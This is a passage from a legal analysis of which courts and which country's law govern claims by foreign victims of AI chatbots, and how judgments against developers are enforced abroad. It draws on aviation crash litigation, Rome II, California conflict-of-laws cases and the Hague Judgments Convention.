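| May 2026 | Samya Stumo, an American health worker | $49.5 million |
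| August 2026 | Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer for the UN World Food Programme | $29 million |

Lawyers for Ms. Garg's family asked for between $80 million and $230 million, and Boeing suggested about $12 million. The two sides settled before closing arguments, but the jury still decided on an award (Wood, 2025, *Boeing Settles Ethiopian Air Case Ahead Of $28M Verdict*). Interest raised it to $35.85 million (Law360, 2025, *Boeing settles first Ethiopian 737 Max damages trial in US federal court*).

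Ms. Stumo's family had refused to sign the 2021 deal. The jury awarded them $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for grief, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026). The court had dismissed their claims for punitive damages against Boeing executives and suppliers, and their lawyers plan to appeal. Mr. Ryan's widow also preferred to have a jury decide rather than take money directly from Boeing, her lawyer said in CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

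Two of the three awards went to foreign families, and even Boeing's suggested $12 million was ten times the reported minimum in the first Lion Air settlements. The threat of having their cases sent to a foreign court probably explains some of that gap, but not all, because the Lion Air figure is a minimum from early in the litigation, before Boeing had admitted anything, and jury verdicts come from the few families who refused to settle.

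### Air India Flight 171

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, in western India. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Indian investigators said in a preliminary report that the switches controlling fuel to both engines had moved to "cutoff" seconds after takeoff. The cockpit recorder captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not.

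That September the families of four passengers sued Boeing and Honeywell, which made the switches, in a Delaware state court. They alleged that the switches could move by accident. By early December 2026 there was no widely reported ruling on whether the case can stay in the United States.

The forum ruling in the Air India case depends largely on why the switches moved. If a pilot moved them, most of the important evidence is in India and the case resembles MH370, but if a design fault moved them, it is more like the MAX cases. Delaware's overwhelming-hardship rule also favors the families, though its courts can still dismiss a foreigner's claim. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an Argentine widow's asbestos claim against DuPont, which has its headquarters there. A forum ruling on the Air India crash could also affect foreigners who sue OpenAI or Anthropic in Delaware.

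Air India has paid faster. By the first anniversary, the airline had paid 2.5 million rupees (about £21,000) each to the families of 96 percent of the dead, according to Massachusetts Sun's *Air India completes interim compensation of Rs 25 lakh each to 96%*. A trust set up by its parent group had given 10 million rupees each to the families of 91 percent. Air India had also paid most of the people injured on the ground, who, as third parties, have no claim under the Montreal Convention. People harmed by a chatbot often have no local company paying them while they pursue the developer.

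### What an AI claimant has and lacks

No judge decided whether the Ethiopian Airlines cases belonged in Chicago, so explaining Boeing's concession requires some inference. The clearest difference from MH370 is that families could trace the crashes to design decisions inside the company. AI claimants can often point to where a model was designed too, but they will find it harder to identify the fault. The MAX's software relied on one sensor and activated repeatedly when that sensor failed, and Boeing corrected this with an update. A dangerous answer from a neural network may have no identifiable cause. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have an advantage because they can point to a specific decision not to call the police.

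The second crash also made local explanations much less convincing. Bad maintenance by an Indonesian airline, which Boeing could suggest as a cause of the first crash, did not explain why an Ethiopian airline's plane went down in a similar way. Lawyers for someone harmed by an AI system should therefore look for users in other countries who received the same kind of answer from it.

Crash victims also get much of their evidence from governments. Under an international aviation agreement, the country where a plane crashes leads an investigation, the country that made the plane takes part, and the results are normally public. Investigators aim to prevent accidents, not to assign liability, and American law keeps the US safety board's conclusions out of damages trials. But lawyers can use the board's factual findings, and they learn where to look for evidence before the company hands over any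 documents. When an investigation fails, as it did for MH370, the families lose this advantage.

No country investigates AI injuries in this way. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the law mainly covers catastrophic risks and loss of control. Developers would not have to report bad medical advice given to someone like Njeri, the invented patient in Nairobi.

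Boeing was also under unusual public pressure. American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived regulators. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, but wrote that the underlying deal failed to secure the "necessary accountability" (Fortune (2025)). One person's kidney failure will not put a developer under that kind of pressure, and OpenAI filed its forum motions despite the outcry over Tumbler Ridge.

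Insurance makes it easier for an aircraft maker to settle claims over hundreds of deaths, though insurers may still resist paying. In 2026, Boeing was in arbitration over coverage for the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row*. Coverage for AI developers is less dependable, and in 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some business policies.

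The chat log is AI's closest equivalent to a flight recorder. A user like Njeri can save her own conversation and show exactly what the chatbot told her. Third-party victims usually have to get the log from the developer, as the people of Tumbler Ridge found. Neither can tell from the log alone whether the company released the model even though its testers had seen the same mistake.

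## Which country's law decides liability and damages

A court in San Francisco or Dublin that agrees to hear a foreign victim's claim will not necessarily award damages under Californian or Irish law unless the defendant has agreed to that law. Defendants rarely do, though Boeing accepted Illinois law for everyone's compensation in its 2021 deal with the Ethiopian Airlines families.

### The place of injury

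American courts once decided nearly every injury case under the law of the place where the injury happened. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted this rule in 1934 in its first *Restatement* of conflict of laws.

Applying the law of the place of injury could produce strange results. In *Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892), railway workers in Alabama failed to notice a faulty link between two freight cars. The link broke after the train crossed into Mississippi, injuring a brakeman. He lived in Alabama and worked for an Alabama company, and Alabama law would have let him recover. But the court applied Mississippi law, which did not make employers pay for a fellow worker's carelessness, so he lost.

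Most states have since dropped the rule, though about ten keep it. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a version in *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), mainly because it is predictable and people expect to be protected by the law of the place where they are. For a foreign victim of a chatbot, the rule nearly always means that the law of her own country applies.

Many American courts now follow the Institute's second *Restatement*, from 1971. The judge applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, considering where the injury and the conduct took place, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centered. In injury cases, the judge applies the law of the place of injury unless another state has a stronger connection.

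Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, uses this approach. In *Bell Helicopter Textron v. Arteaga* (2015), its Supreme Court applied Mexican law to a helicopter crash in Mexico that killed Mexican citizens, although the manufacturer was based in Texas. So a foreigner who sues a developer in Delaware may find it easier to keep her case there than to get damages under American law.

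### California's three steps

California uses a different method, the governmental-interest test:

1. The judge checks whether the laws of the places involved differ on the point in dispute.
2. If they do, the judge considers why each place has its rule, and whether that purpose covers these people and events. If only one place has a real interest, the conflict is "false" and the judge applies that place's law.
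3. If both have a real interest, the judge applies the law of the place whose policy would suffer more from being set aside.

The judge applies this test separately to each disputed issue, so one country's law can govern fault and another's can govern damages. A party who wants foreign law must ask for it; otherwise California law applies. Federal judges in California use the same test for claims under state law.

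*Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) is the best precedent for foreign victims. A Mexican man died in a car accident in California, and his widow and children in Mexico sued the Californians involved. Mexican law would have limited their damages to less than $2,000. California's Supreme Court reasoned that a country limits damages to protect defendants, and that Mexico had no reason to protect Californian drivers from paying a Mexican family. It therefore applied California law, which had no limit.

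The Tumbler Ridge families can make the same argument. British Columbia's rules, which may leave a bereaved parent with little more than funeral costs, protect defendants and their insurers from larger awards. But OpenAI is a Californian company, and the province itself is suing it in California, so it is hard for OpenAI to claim that a larger award from a San Francisco jury would undermine the province's policy.

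OpenAI can answer that Mr. Hurtado died in California, whereas the victims of the shooting died in British Columbia. It can also cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), in which a man exposed to asbestos at an Oklahoma refinery in 1957 moved to California and fell ill decades later. An Oklahoma statute barred his claim because too much time had passed. California's Supreme Court let the manufacturer, which was based outside Oklahoma, use the statute, partly because a state may limit liability to attract outside companies. A developer could make the same argument about British Columbia or Kenya, which presumably want AI companies to offer services there.

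But another part of *McCann* helps victims, because the court thought that a state ordinarily has the main interest in regulating conduct within its borders. The families can argue that they are complaining about a decision by OpenAI staff in San Francisco. How a judge describes the wrong therefore matters a lot. A failure to act on a warning in June 2025 happened in California, but British Columbia has a better claim to regulate the supply of a dangerous service to a user in Tumbler Ridge.

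Federal judges have sometimes taken the second view. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), a class action about advertising for a braking system, the federal appeals court for the western states held that buyers outside California could not all rely on its law, even though Honda's American headquarters was there. The court reasoned that each buyer's own state had a stronger interest than California in deciding how to balance consumer protection against the cost to business.

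Contract terms may give a user a simpler route. In *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that a clause choosing the law that governs an agreement also covers related tort claims. If Njeri, the invented patient in Nairobi, accepted terms that choose California law as well as California courts, she could hold the developer to its own clause and avoid the interest test. The same terms probably limit what the developer has to pay, so she would need to show that this limit doesn't cover her kidney failure. Third-party victims have no contract to rely on and have to win under the interest test.

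### Rome II

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use a 2007 regulation called Rome II for most claims outside contract, and England has kept a version of it. The main rule, in Article 4, is that courts apply the law of the country where the direct damage happened, regardless of where the defendant acted or where the victim later felt the consequences.

There are two exceptions. If both sides live in the same country, its law applies instead. The judge can also apply another country's law if the case is "manifestly" more closely connected with that country, for example because the parties already had a contract.

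Von Hein's *Forward to the Past* defends the main rule on economic grounds. A company can usually foresee that its acts may cause harm in another country, and it has to bear the cost of that harm under local standards. The victim can buy insurance that fits the law she knows. This reasoning applies well to a developer that knowingly sells a chatbot in 100 countries, though the rule requires the developer to learn 100 sets of laws.

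Judges must apply the selected law even if it comes from outside the EU. If Njeri sues an Irish subsidiary in Dublin, the court must apply Kenyan law under Article 4. An Irish judge would hear her case, and the defendant may have money in Ireland, but Irish and EU damages rules would not apply.

Product claims have their own sequence in Article 5. If the victim and the producer live in different countries and no closer connection exists, the judge goes through these options in order:

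1. the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there;
2. the law of the country where she acquired it, if it was on sale there;
3. the law of the country where the damage happened, if it was on sale there.

Under Article 5, a producer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales of that type of product in the selected country can have the law of its home country applied instead. This could matter when people use a chatbot in a country where the developer doesn't offer it. If a French developer blocks access from a country, and someone there gets around the block and is hurt, a court might apply French law, which could be more generous to the victim than the law of their own country.

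Von Hein calls the sequence unwieldy, and it does not apply across the whole EU. Seven member states, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, follow a 1973 Hague convention on product liability instead. Two EU courts can therefore apply different laws to the same accident, which gives claimants a reason to sue in the court whose choice of law favours them.

It is also unclear whether Article 5 covers a chatbot. Lawyers usually take the meaning of "product" from the EU's Product Liability Directive. When von Hein wrote, that directive covered physical goods and probably standard software on a disc, but scholars disagreed about custom software. The directive's replacement expressly includes software, so judges will probably read Article 5 as including it too, though Rome II has not changed.

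Three other provisions matter for AI:

- Under Article 14, people can agree on the governing law after an injury, but only businesses can do so beforehand. A developer can't use its consumer terms to fix the law for a future injury claim.
- Under Article 17, a judge who applies the victim's law must still take account, as far as appropriate, of the safety rules where the defendant acted. Large developers in California have had to publish safety plans since January 2026. A German judge applying German law could treat a breach of that duty as evidence of carelessness. Compliance would help the developer but would not excuse it automatically.
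- Article 26 lets a court refuse to apply a foreign rule that clearly offends its own country's basic values. The regulation's preamble gives excessive punitive damages as an example, so a claimant who persuaded a German court to use California law might still not get them.

Rome II doesn't cover privacy or defamation, so each country uses its own rules for a chatbot's false statements about someone. Germany normally applies the law of the place where the defendant acted but lets the victim choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. Von Hein points out that Rome II also excludes claims against governments for using public power. A person hurt by a police force's surveillance system would therefore need to look at national rules.

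### When the harm has no obvious place

Svantesson gives the example of an AI tool with links to five countries, but most of those links are irrelevant to choice of law when the harm is a bodily injury. A judge applying Article 4 needs to know only where the person was hurt, not where the servers are or where the training took place. A Californian judge also has no reason to consider a data center in Finland unless a Finnish policy is at stake.

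Psychological harm is harder to locate. A student from Warsaw might talk to a chatbot for months, spend the summer in Portugal, and have a breakdown there. Under Article 4, the two sides could argue over whether her illness began in Poland or Portugal, and they might need psychiatrists to settle it. Under Article 5, Polish law applies because she lives in Poland and the chatbot is on sale there. Treating chatbots as products would therefore settle which country's law applies in cases like hers, as well as making liability stricter.

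A victim's relatives have less choice. In *Lazar v. Allianz* (2015), family members in Romania claimed for their own losses after a woman died in a road accident in Italy. The EU's Court of Justice held that those losses were indirect consequences of the accident, so Italian law applied.

Which country's law applies can make a large difference to compensation. In *HUK-Coburg* (2024), a Bulgarian couple's daughter had died in a crash in Germany. German law at the time compensated parents for grief only if it had damaged their health, while Bulgarian law let judges award a fair sum. The Court of Justice allowed a Bulgarian judge to apply the Bulgarian rule instead of the German one only under narrow conditions.

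In *Wunner* (2026), an Austrian player who had lost money at an online casino sued two directors of its Maltese operator. The Court of Justice treated the loss as happening where the player lived. An investor who loses savings after following a chatbot's advice could cite this ruling to claim under her own country's law. But the directors had allegedly broken a national ban on unlicensed gambling, and most countries have no similar licensing rule for chatbots.

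If a model gives the same wrong dose to 1,000 patients in 40 countries, a court hearing all their claims may have to apply the laws of all 40. In the United States, that makes a class action very hard to justify, because the judge has to find enough common legal questions. Patients can sue separately, but each must then pay for an expert on her own country's law, while the developer's lawyers can reuse their work on the model in every case.

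When one person suffers harm in several countries, Rome II applies each country's law to the damage that occurred there. This is manageable when a company loses sales in France and Italy, but it would be absurd when a false rumor reaches every country. Privacy and defamation claims avoid this problem only because Rome II excludes them.

### A special rule for AI

On October 20, 2020, the European Parliament voted by a large majority for a draft regulation on AI liability. It would have made operators of high-risk systems liable for harm even without fault, up to €2 million for a death or injury, and operators of other systems liable only if they were at fault.

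The draft regulation would apply if an AI system caused harm on EU territory, and no contract could change this. For lower-risk systems, the law of the member state where the harm occurred would set the time limits for claims and the amount of compensation.

Von Hein thought this was a step backward from Rome II. If a high-risk system in Freiburg, Germany, injured someone just across the border in Basel, Switzerland, the new liability would not apply. The draft also had no exception for parties who live in the same country and did not let judges choose a more closely connected law. He compared it to the American *Restatement* of 1934, and noted that the Parliament did not mention Rome II in its recitals.

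He also objected to splitting a claim between two laws. EU law would define fault, but a national law would set the time limit for suing. If that national law had different time limits for different types of fault, the judge would have to guess which type matched the EU definition.

That criticism is convincing as a point about drafting. His complaint that the territorial rule favored operators over consumers is weaker, because the draft left ordinary product liability claims in place. A German tourist hurt outside the EU would have lost the new strict liability, but could still have used Article 5 to bring a product claim under German law. A fixed rule also has one advantage, since everyone hurt inside the EU would have known they had a minimum level of protection, whatever the developer's terms said.

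The draft never became law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, mostly about evidence, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The Commission published its review of Rome II in January 2025 without proposing a new rule on AI. In July 2025 a study for the Parliament by the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. Lawmakers who took up that idea would have to decide whether to write another territorial rule or leave the choice of law to Rome II.

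### How far a statute reaches

A claimant can sue in the right court under her own country's law and still lose because the statute she relies on doesn't cover what happened abroad. This issue is separate from choice of law, and *Clare v. Meta* is the clearest AI example so far.

Kerry Clare and other authors proposed a class action in the Federal Court of Canada over Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. Sookman reports that Justice Gagné struck out their claim on November 24, 2026. Entangled Text explains that Canada's Copyright Act gave them no claim because the copying and training had taken place in the United States.

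The ruling does not directly contradict *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*, where Justice Kimmel left this question for later. Carters' *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* explains that she saw it as part of the merits, which a judge should not decide on a jurisdiction motion. OpenAI can therefore still win on that point, though the publishers also have claims that don't depend on the Copyright Act.

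In an earlier Federal Court case, the trustee of the late director Bruce Gowers sued over music videos Gowers had made for Queen. The defendants argued that any copying by YouTube took place in the United States. The court rejected that objection in January 2026, according to Belmore Law's *MAMMA MIA, LET THE CLAIM GO*. The evidence about YouTube's systems was either inadmissible or mixed, so it was not "plain and obvious" that no copying had happened in Canada. The court struck out the claim for other reasons but let the trustee amend it. It would therefore help authors suing a developer to look for any copying on Canadian computers before they file.

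More rulings are likely. James MacKinnon, who wrote three books that Meta allegedly used, filed a proposed class action in British Columbia in April 2025 (Singh, 2025, *Canadian author files class action against Meta*). A group of authors is also suing in Quebec, and Meta made its territorial argument at a hearing in October 2026.

In an English case with a similar result, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the use of its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped the training claim before the trial ended because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. If other courts apply their country's rules on copying only to training done there, a developer can avoid those rules by training its models somewhere else.

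Patent holders have done better. According to National Law Review, the court in *Munchkin v. Angelcare*, which involved an American parent company with no Canadian office, held that a company can't escape liability by "making arrangements" abroad that lead to infringement in Canada. The difference is partly that patent and copyright law forbid different acts. A company infringes a patent by selling or using the invention, which happened in Canada. Copyright law forbids copying, and an AI developer can copy a book once, in one place, before anyone in Canada uses the model.

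Most injured people don't need to ask whether the law applies to conduct abroad, because negligence law covers harm done in a country by someone acting outside it. The Saskatchewan family in *Moran v. Pyle* could sue over a light bulb made in Ontario. But a claimant who adds a claim under a statute has to check whether that statute applies to conduct abroad. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, lets people claim compensation from foreign companies that offer services in the EU.

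The issue may also come up in the Tumbler Ridge cases, since the families accuse OpenAI of breaking California's unfair competition law. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), California's Supreme Court refused to apply that law to unpaid overtime that employees from other states had worked outside California, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay it. OpenAI could argue that the shooting also happened outside California. The families could reply that the unlawful act in *Sullivan* was the failure to pay workers in other states, while OpenAI's alleged wrong was the decision it made in San Francisco.

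### One death under three laws

In a hypothetical case, a 38-year-old man follows a chatbot's medical advice and dies after two days in the hospital. He had a permanent job, earned $24,000 a year after tax and spent two-thirds of it on his wife and two children.

| | California | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Negligence, or strict liability if the chatbot is a product | Negligence, or strict liability under EU product rules | Negligence, or strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act if it covers the chatbot |
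| Lost support | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually by a formula |
| The family's personal loss | Love and companionship, with no general limit | Grief, usually about €10,000 per close relative | A fixed sum of under $1,000 per close relative |
| Punitive damages | Possible, through the estate | No | Rare |
| Lawyers | Each side pays its own, often from a share of the award | The loser pays both sides' standard fees | Shares of the award banned, and winners recover little of their costs |

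Liability is uncertain in all three places. California courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers defective products and faulty services, but its definition of a service excludes free services, so the family of someone who used a free chatbot might have to prove ordinary negligence.

The amounts for lost support are similar in India, Germany and California. Indian judges often borrow a formula from road accident cases. They add 50 percent to the income of a man under 40 with a permanent job, to allow for future raises, then subtract a third for his own expenses and multiply by 15, a number based on his age. That gives $24,000 × 1.5 × 2/3 × 15, or $360,000. In Germany or California, a rough estimate is $16,000 a year until he would have turned 67. At a discount rate of 2 percent, that is worth about $350,000 today.

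The payments for the family's personal loss differ far more. The German widow and children would get about €30,000 (roughly $35,000) between them, for a total of around $385,000. The Indian total would be about $362,000. A California jury might award $3 million for the loss of a husband and father, bringing the total to $3.35 million. If the lawyer took 40 percent, the family would keep about $2 million before expenses.

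Punitive damages could increase the California figure further. The family can't claim them for the death itself, but his estate can seek them because he lived for two days after the injury. The estate would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the developer acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

The example also doesn't show the biggest difference, which is wages. Most people in India earn much less than $24,000. If the man had earned $2,400, the Indian formula would give his family $36,000. Indian law allows large awards, but usually only when the victim had a large income. In *Balram Prasad v. Kunal Saha* (2013), India's Supreme Court awarded about $1 million, before interest, after a psychologist who had lived in the United States died through medical negligence. The court refused to apply the road accident formula mechanically.

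If the Indian widow sued in San Francisco and the judge chose Indian law for damages, she could still promise her lawyer 40 percent of the award. At the higher salary, her lawyer would earn about $145,000 for winning. Expert witnesses on medicine, machine learning and Indian law could cost more than that, so the lawyer would need good reason to think *Hurtado* would help the widow before taking the case.

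## Collecting on a judgment in another country

A claimant who wins in her own country often has to start a second case in the United States to collect, because the developer keeps most of its money there. No treaty obliges American courts to honor foreign money judgments, and the rules come mainly from state law, apart from a federal statute on defamation.

### From Nairobi to a California bank account

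Suppose that Njeri, the invented patient in Nairobi whose kidneys failed, has won $200,000 in a Kenyan court. California's recognition statute, as published in Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020), covers only money judgments that are final, conclusive and enforceable where they were issued. It excludes judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties. In *Manco Contracting v. Bezdikian* (2008), which concerned a judgment from Qatar, the California Supreme Court used the foreign country's law to decide whether a judgment under appeal is final. If the developer appeals in Nairobi, Njeri may therefore have to wait to collect in California.

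Njeri then files a new lawsuit in California to have the judgment recognized, as Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1718* requires. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*, she has ten years to file from the date the judgment took effect in Kenya, or less if it expires there sooner. The judge does not retry the case. She has to show only that her judgment is a kind the law covers, and the developer has to prove any reason for refusing it.

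Under Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1716*, a judge must always refuse if Kenya's legal system as a whole lacks impartial courts or fair procedures, if the Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over the developer, or if it had no power over that type of case. The judge must also refuse in any of the following situations, unless Njeri shows a good reason that outweighs the problem:

- the developer did not get notice in time to defend itself;
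- fraud kept it from properly presenting its case;
- the judgment, or the claim behind it, offends the public policy of California or the United States;
- the parties had agreed to settle the dispute somewhere else;
- the Kenyan court was seriously inconvenient, and its jurisdiction rested only on someone handing the papers to the defendant there;
- the circumstances raise substantial doubt about the court's integrity in this case;
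- this particular case fell short of due process.

Until 2018, California law gave judges more freedom to enforce foreign judgments despite defects such as an unfair trial. A legislative committee had questioned whether a California court should ever enforce a judgment from an unfair trial. The California Law Revision Commission's *Recognition of Tribal and Foreign Court Money Judgments* (2016) recommended keeping the judges' discretion, but the legislature required claimants to justify enforcing a defective judgment.

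The commission's examples still suggest what a good reason might be. A defendant may complain of a corrupt trial judge after ignoring an appeal that would have fixed the problem, or it may have helped cause the problem. A developer that stays out of the Nairobi proceedings to protect its objection to jurisdiction therefore takes a risk, because if that objection fails, its absence makes its other complaints less convincing.

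The fraud exception covers only fraud that kept the developer from presenting its case, such as hiding the date of a hearing. If Njeri had faked her chat log, the developer could have exposed this in Nairobi by producing its own copy, so a California judge might not let it object to the log later.

Once a judge recognizes the judgment, Njeri can enforce it like a California one, under Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1719*. She can have officials take the money from the developer's bank accounts. Legalmondo's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Titles in California* gives a lawyers' estimate of six months to two years for recognition, in addition to the years she has already spent suing in Kenya.

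### False statements by a chatbot

Foreign defamation judgments face a much tougher test under the SPEECH Act, which binds both state and federal courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SPEECH Act*. Congress passed the law to stop "libel tourism", in which people sue in countries whose libel laws favor claimants.

The claimant has the burden of proof (Goldman 2010, *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230*). She has to meet the American free-speech standard and show that the foreign court's jurisdiction satisfied American due process. The developer can defend itself abroad without losing these objections (FindLaw, *Recognition of foreign defamation judgments*). If it defeats her on these grounds, she will normally have to pay its lawyers' fees.

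*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how hard the American standard is to meet. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, and partly because Mr. Walters had not shown the company was at fault. On similar facts, the Australian mayor could have won in Australia and still collected nothing in the United States.

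The SPEECH Act also blocks judgments that conflict with section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Courts have not settled whether section 230 protects a developer from liability for its own chatbot's answers.

Calling a defamation claim something else probably won't help, because the definition in Justia's *Foreign Judgments* includes "similar" claims that false speech damaged someone's reputation or caused emotional distress. The definition shouldn't cover Njeri's claim, since she is suing over harm to her kidneys, but a developer might try to use it against someone whose only injury was distress at a chatbot's false statements.

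### The Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body, has drafted a treaty that could replace some of these national rules. HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) requires courts in member countries to honor one another's civil judgments without reviewing the merits, provided the case has one of the connections listed in the treaty. Courts can still refuse for reasons such as fraud, inadequate notice and public policy, and can refuse to enforce punitive damages.

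The treaty took effect in September 2023, and its members are mostly European. The status table in HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement* lists the EU and all its member states except Denmark, along with the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026) reports that Kosovo ratified on November 30. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified. Canada, India, Kenya and China are not members.

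American ratification of the treaty would not help anyone who has already sued abroad, because the treaty applies only if it bound both countries when the foreign case began. It also excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, so it would not cover a judgment for the Australian mayor, or one for the Canadian publishers on their copyright claims against OpenAI.

### Where a developer's act takes place

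For bodily injury, the main route is Article 5(1)(j). Wherever the injury happened, a judgment qualifies if "the act or omission directly causing such harm occurred in the State of origin", meaning the country whose court gave the judgment.

Suppose a patient in Lyon is injured after following dangerous advice from a Google DeepMind model and wins damages against the London company in a French court. She then tries to collect in England under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which applies between France and the United Kingdom. Article 5(1)(j) helps her only if the act that directly caused her injury took place in France. The company will argue that the act took place in London, where its staff designed, tested and approved the model. If an English judge agrees, she cannot rely on Article 5(1)(j), even though the French court was entitled to hear the case under its own law.

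The official commentary in HCCH's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Second Session* (2023) discusses almost the same problem. It says that a judgment against a foreign manufacturer may not qualify if the defect was in the design or production. But if the claim is that the manufacturer failed to warn people, a claimant might argue that the omission happened where the customer bought or used the product. The commentary leaves this point to national courts.

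The patient should therefore argue that DeepMind failed to warn her and that the warning was missing from her screen in Lyon. She could also argue that the act "directly" causing her injury was the chatbot's answer, which she received in France. These arguments are reasonable, but the company can reply that its staff also decided in London which warnings to show. If courts accept that reply, the provision will largely not apply to a developer that makes every important decision at headquarters.

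Article 5(1)(j) also does not cover financial loss or psychological harm without a physical injury. The commentary leaves open whether it covers a widow's claim over her husband's death. A person hurt abroad cannot rely under it on continuing pain at home, which was enough to let the English claimant in *Brownlie* sue in England.

The treaty has other routes to enforcement, but a careful developer can avoid most of them. One applies if the developer has a branch, not just a subsidiary, in the victim's country and the claim arose from that branch's activities. Another usually applies if the developer argues the merits without objecting to jurisdiction, so developers have good reason to object early.

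Express consent also counts, but only if the defendant gave it "in the course of the proceedings" that led to the judgment. A promise to an earlier court that sent the case abroad may not be enough, so the claimant should ask the developer to repeat its consent in the new court. But under California's rule, an earlier agreement also counts.

The treaty lets countries keep rules more generous than its own. California's list of acceptable grounds for jurisdiction is open-ended, so Njeri could still rely on the developer's business in Kenya even if the United States joined. Membership matters more in countries such as Austria and Sweden, which normally require a treaty to enforce a judgment from outside the EU.

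### Chevron in Ecuador

Residents of Ecuador's Amazon region sued Texaco in New York in 1993, alleging that it had polluted their land and water while drilling for oil. After a judge dismissed the case in 2001, they sued in Ecuador in 2003. By then Texaco had merged with Chevron.

Robertson explains why Ecuador was riskier than Texaco had expected. Many Latin American countries resented American forum dismissals, and the Latin American Parliament drafted a model law that let courts apply foreign standards for damages if the claimant asked. An expert working for the Ecuadorian court recommended a judgment of $27 billion.

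In February 2011 the Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion, roughly half of it in punitive damages. Ecuador's highest court removed the punitive damages in 2013, leaving about $9.5 billion. As a condition of the New York dismissal, Texaco had promised to pay any judgment, but it had kept the right to object under New York's recognition statute.

Chevron sued the residents' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, and others in New York. In March 2014 Judge Lewis Kaplan found that the residents' legal team had secretly written the court expert's report and the judgment, and had promised the Ecuadorian judge $500,000. Chevron was paying the main witness to the bribe, a former judge, and had moved him to the United States. He later admitted that parts of his account were inaccurate. But the judgment also contained text from the legal team's private files. The appeals court upheld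 Kaplan's ruling in 2016, and an international arbitration tribunal also found fraud in 2018.

Kaplan barred Donziger and two of the residents from enforcing the judgment in the United States, but he could not invalidate it in other countries. The residents tried to enforce it in Canada, Brazil and Argentina. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada let their recognition case proceed. Ontario's courts later refused to let them take the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, because it was a separate company that owed them nothing. Courts in Brazil and Argentina also rejected their claims.

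The residents never collected the $9.5 billion, and no American court decided whether Texaco's pollution had harmed them. Their lawyers' misconduct ruined the judgment for people who may have had good claims. Chevron spent years and a lot of money fighting a judgment from the country where Texaco had asked for the case to be heard.

### The banana workers in Nicaragua

The other well-known warning concerns DBCP, a pesticide that can make men sterile. Dow and Shell made it, and Dole used it on banana plantations. After a federal judge in Texas dismissed thousands of foreign workers' claims in 1995, Nicaragua passed a law in 2000 for its own workers. Companies had to deposit about $100,000 before they could defend a case and had three days to answer it. If a worker was sterile and had been exposed to DBCP, judges had to presume that the pesticide was the cause, and the companies could not rebut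 that presumption.

Eric Lasker, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, describes a Nicaraguan judgment in Law Journal Newsletters. The court awarded $489 million to 465 workers against "Dole Food Corporation", which does not exist. When the real company, Dole Food Company, tried to join the case, the court refused because the workers had not named it. Two American lawyers then tried to enforce the judgment in the United States and repeatedly told federal judges that it named the right company. They dropped the case just before an appeal hearing, and a court-appointed investigator recommended fines of nearly $400,000.

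Another group asked a federal court in Florida to recognize a $97 million judgment for 150 workers. The judge refused in 2009. He found that the Nicaraguan court had no jurisdiction, that the special law violated due process, and that Nicaragua lacked impartial courts. The appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011 but did not rule on whether Nicaragua's courts as a whole were impartial.

Some workers sued in California instead. In 2007 a jury in Los Angeles awarded six of them a total of $5 million and rejected the claims of six others. Dole then produced evidence that lawyers had recruited men who had never worked on banana plantations and coached them to lie. In 2009 the judge dismissed two related cases, finding a "broader conspiracy that permeates all DBCP litigation arising from Nicaragua". The jury's award was overturned in 2010. Much of Dole's evidence came from secret witnesses, which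 made it harder for the workers' side to test.

Lasker thinks companies should consider staying in American courts, where they have better tools for exposing false claims. American courts have allowed Dole, for example, to question claimants in detail, which a Nicaraguan judge might not have done. Lasker has a professional interest in giving this advice, and he picked cases that his side won. Still, his advice makes sense for an AI developer, which might prefer a California judge's powers over evidence to an unfamiliar court that resents American technology companies.

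### The gap between the two tests

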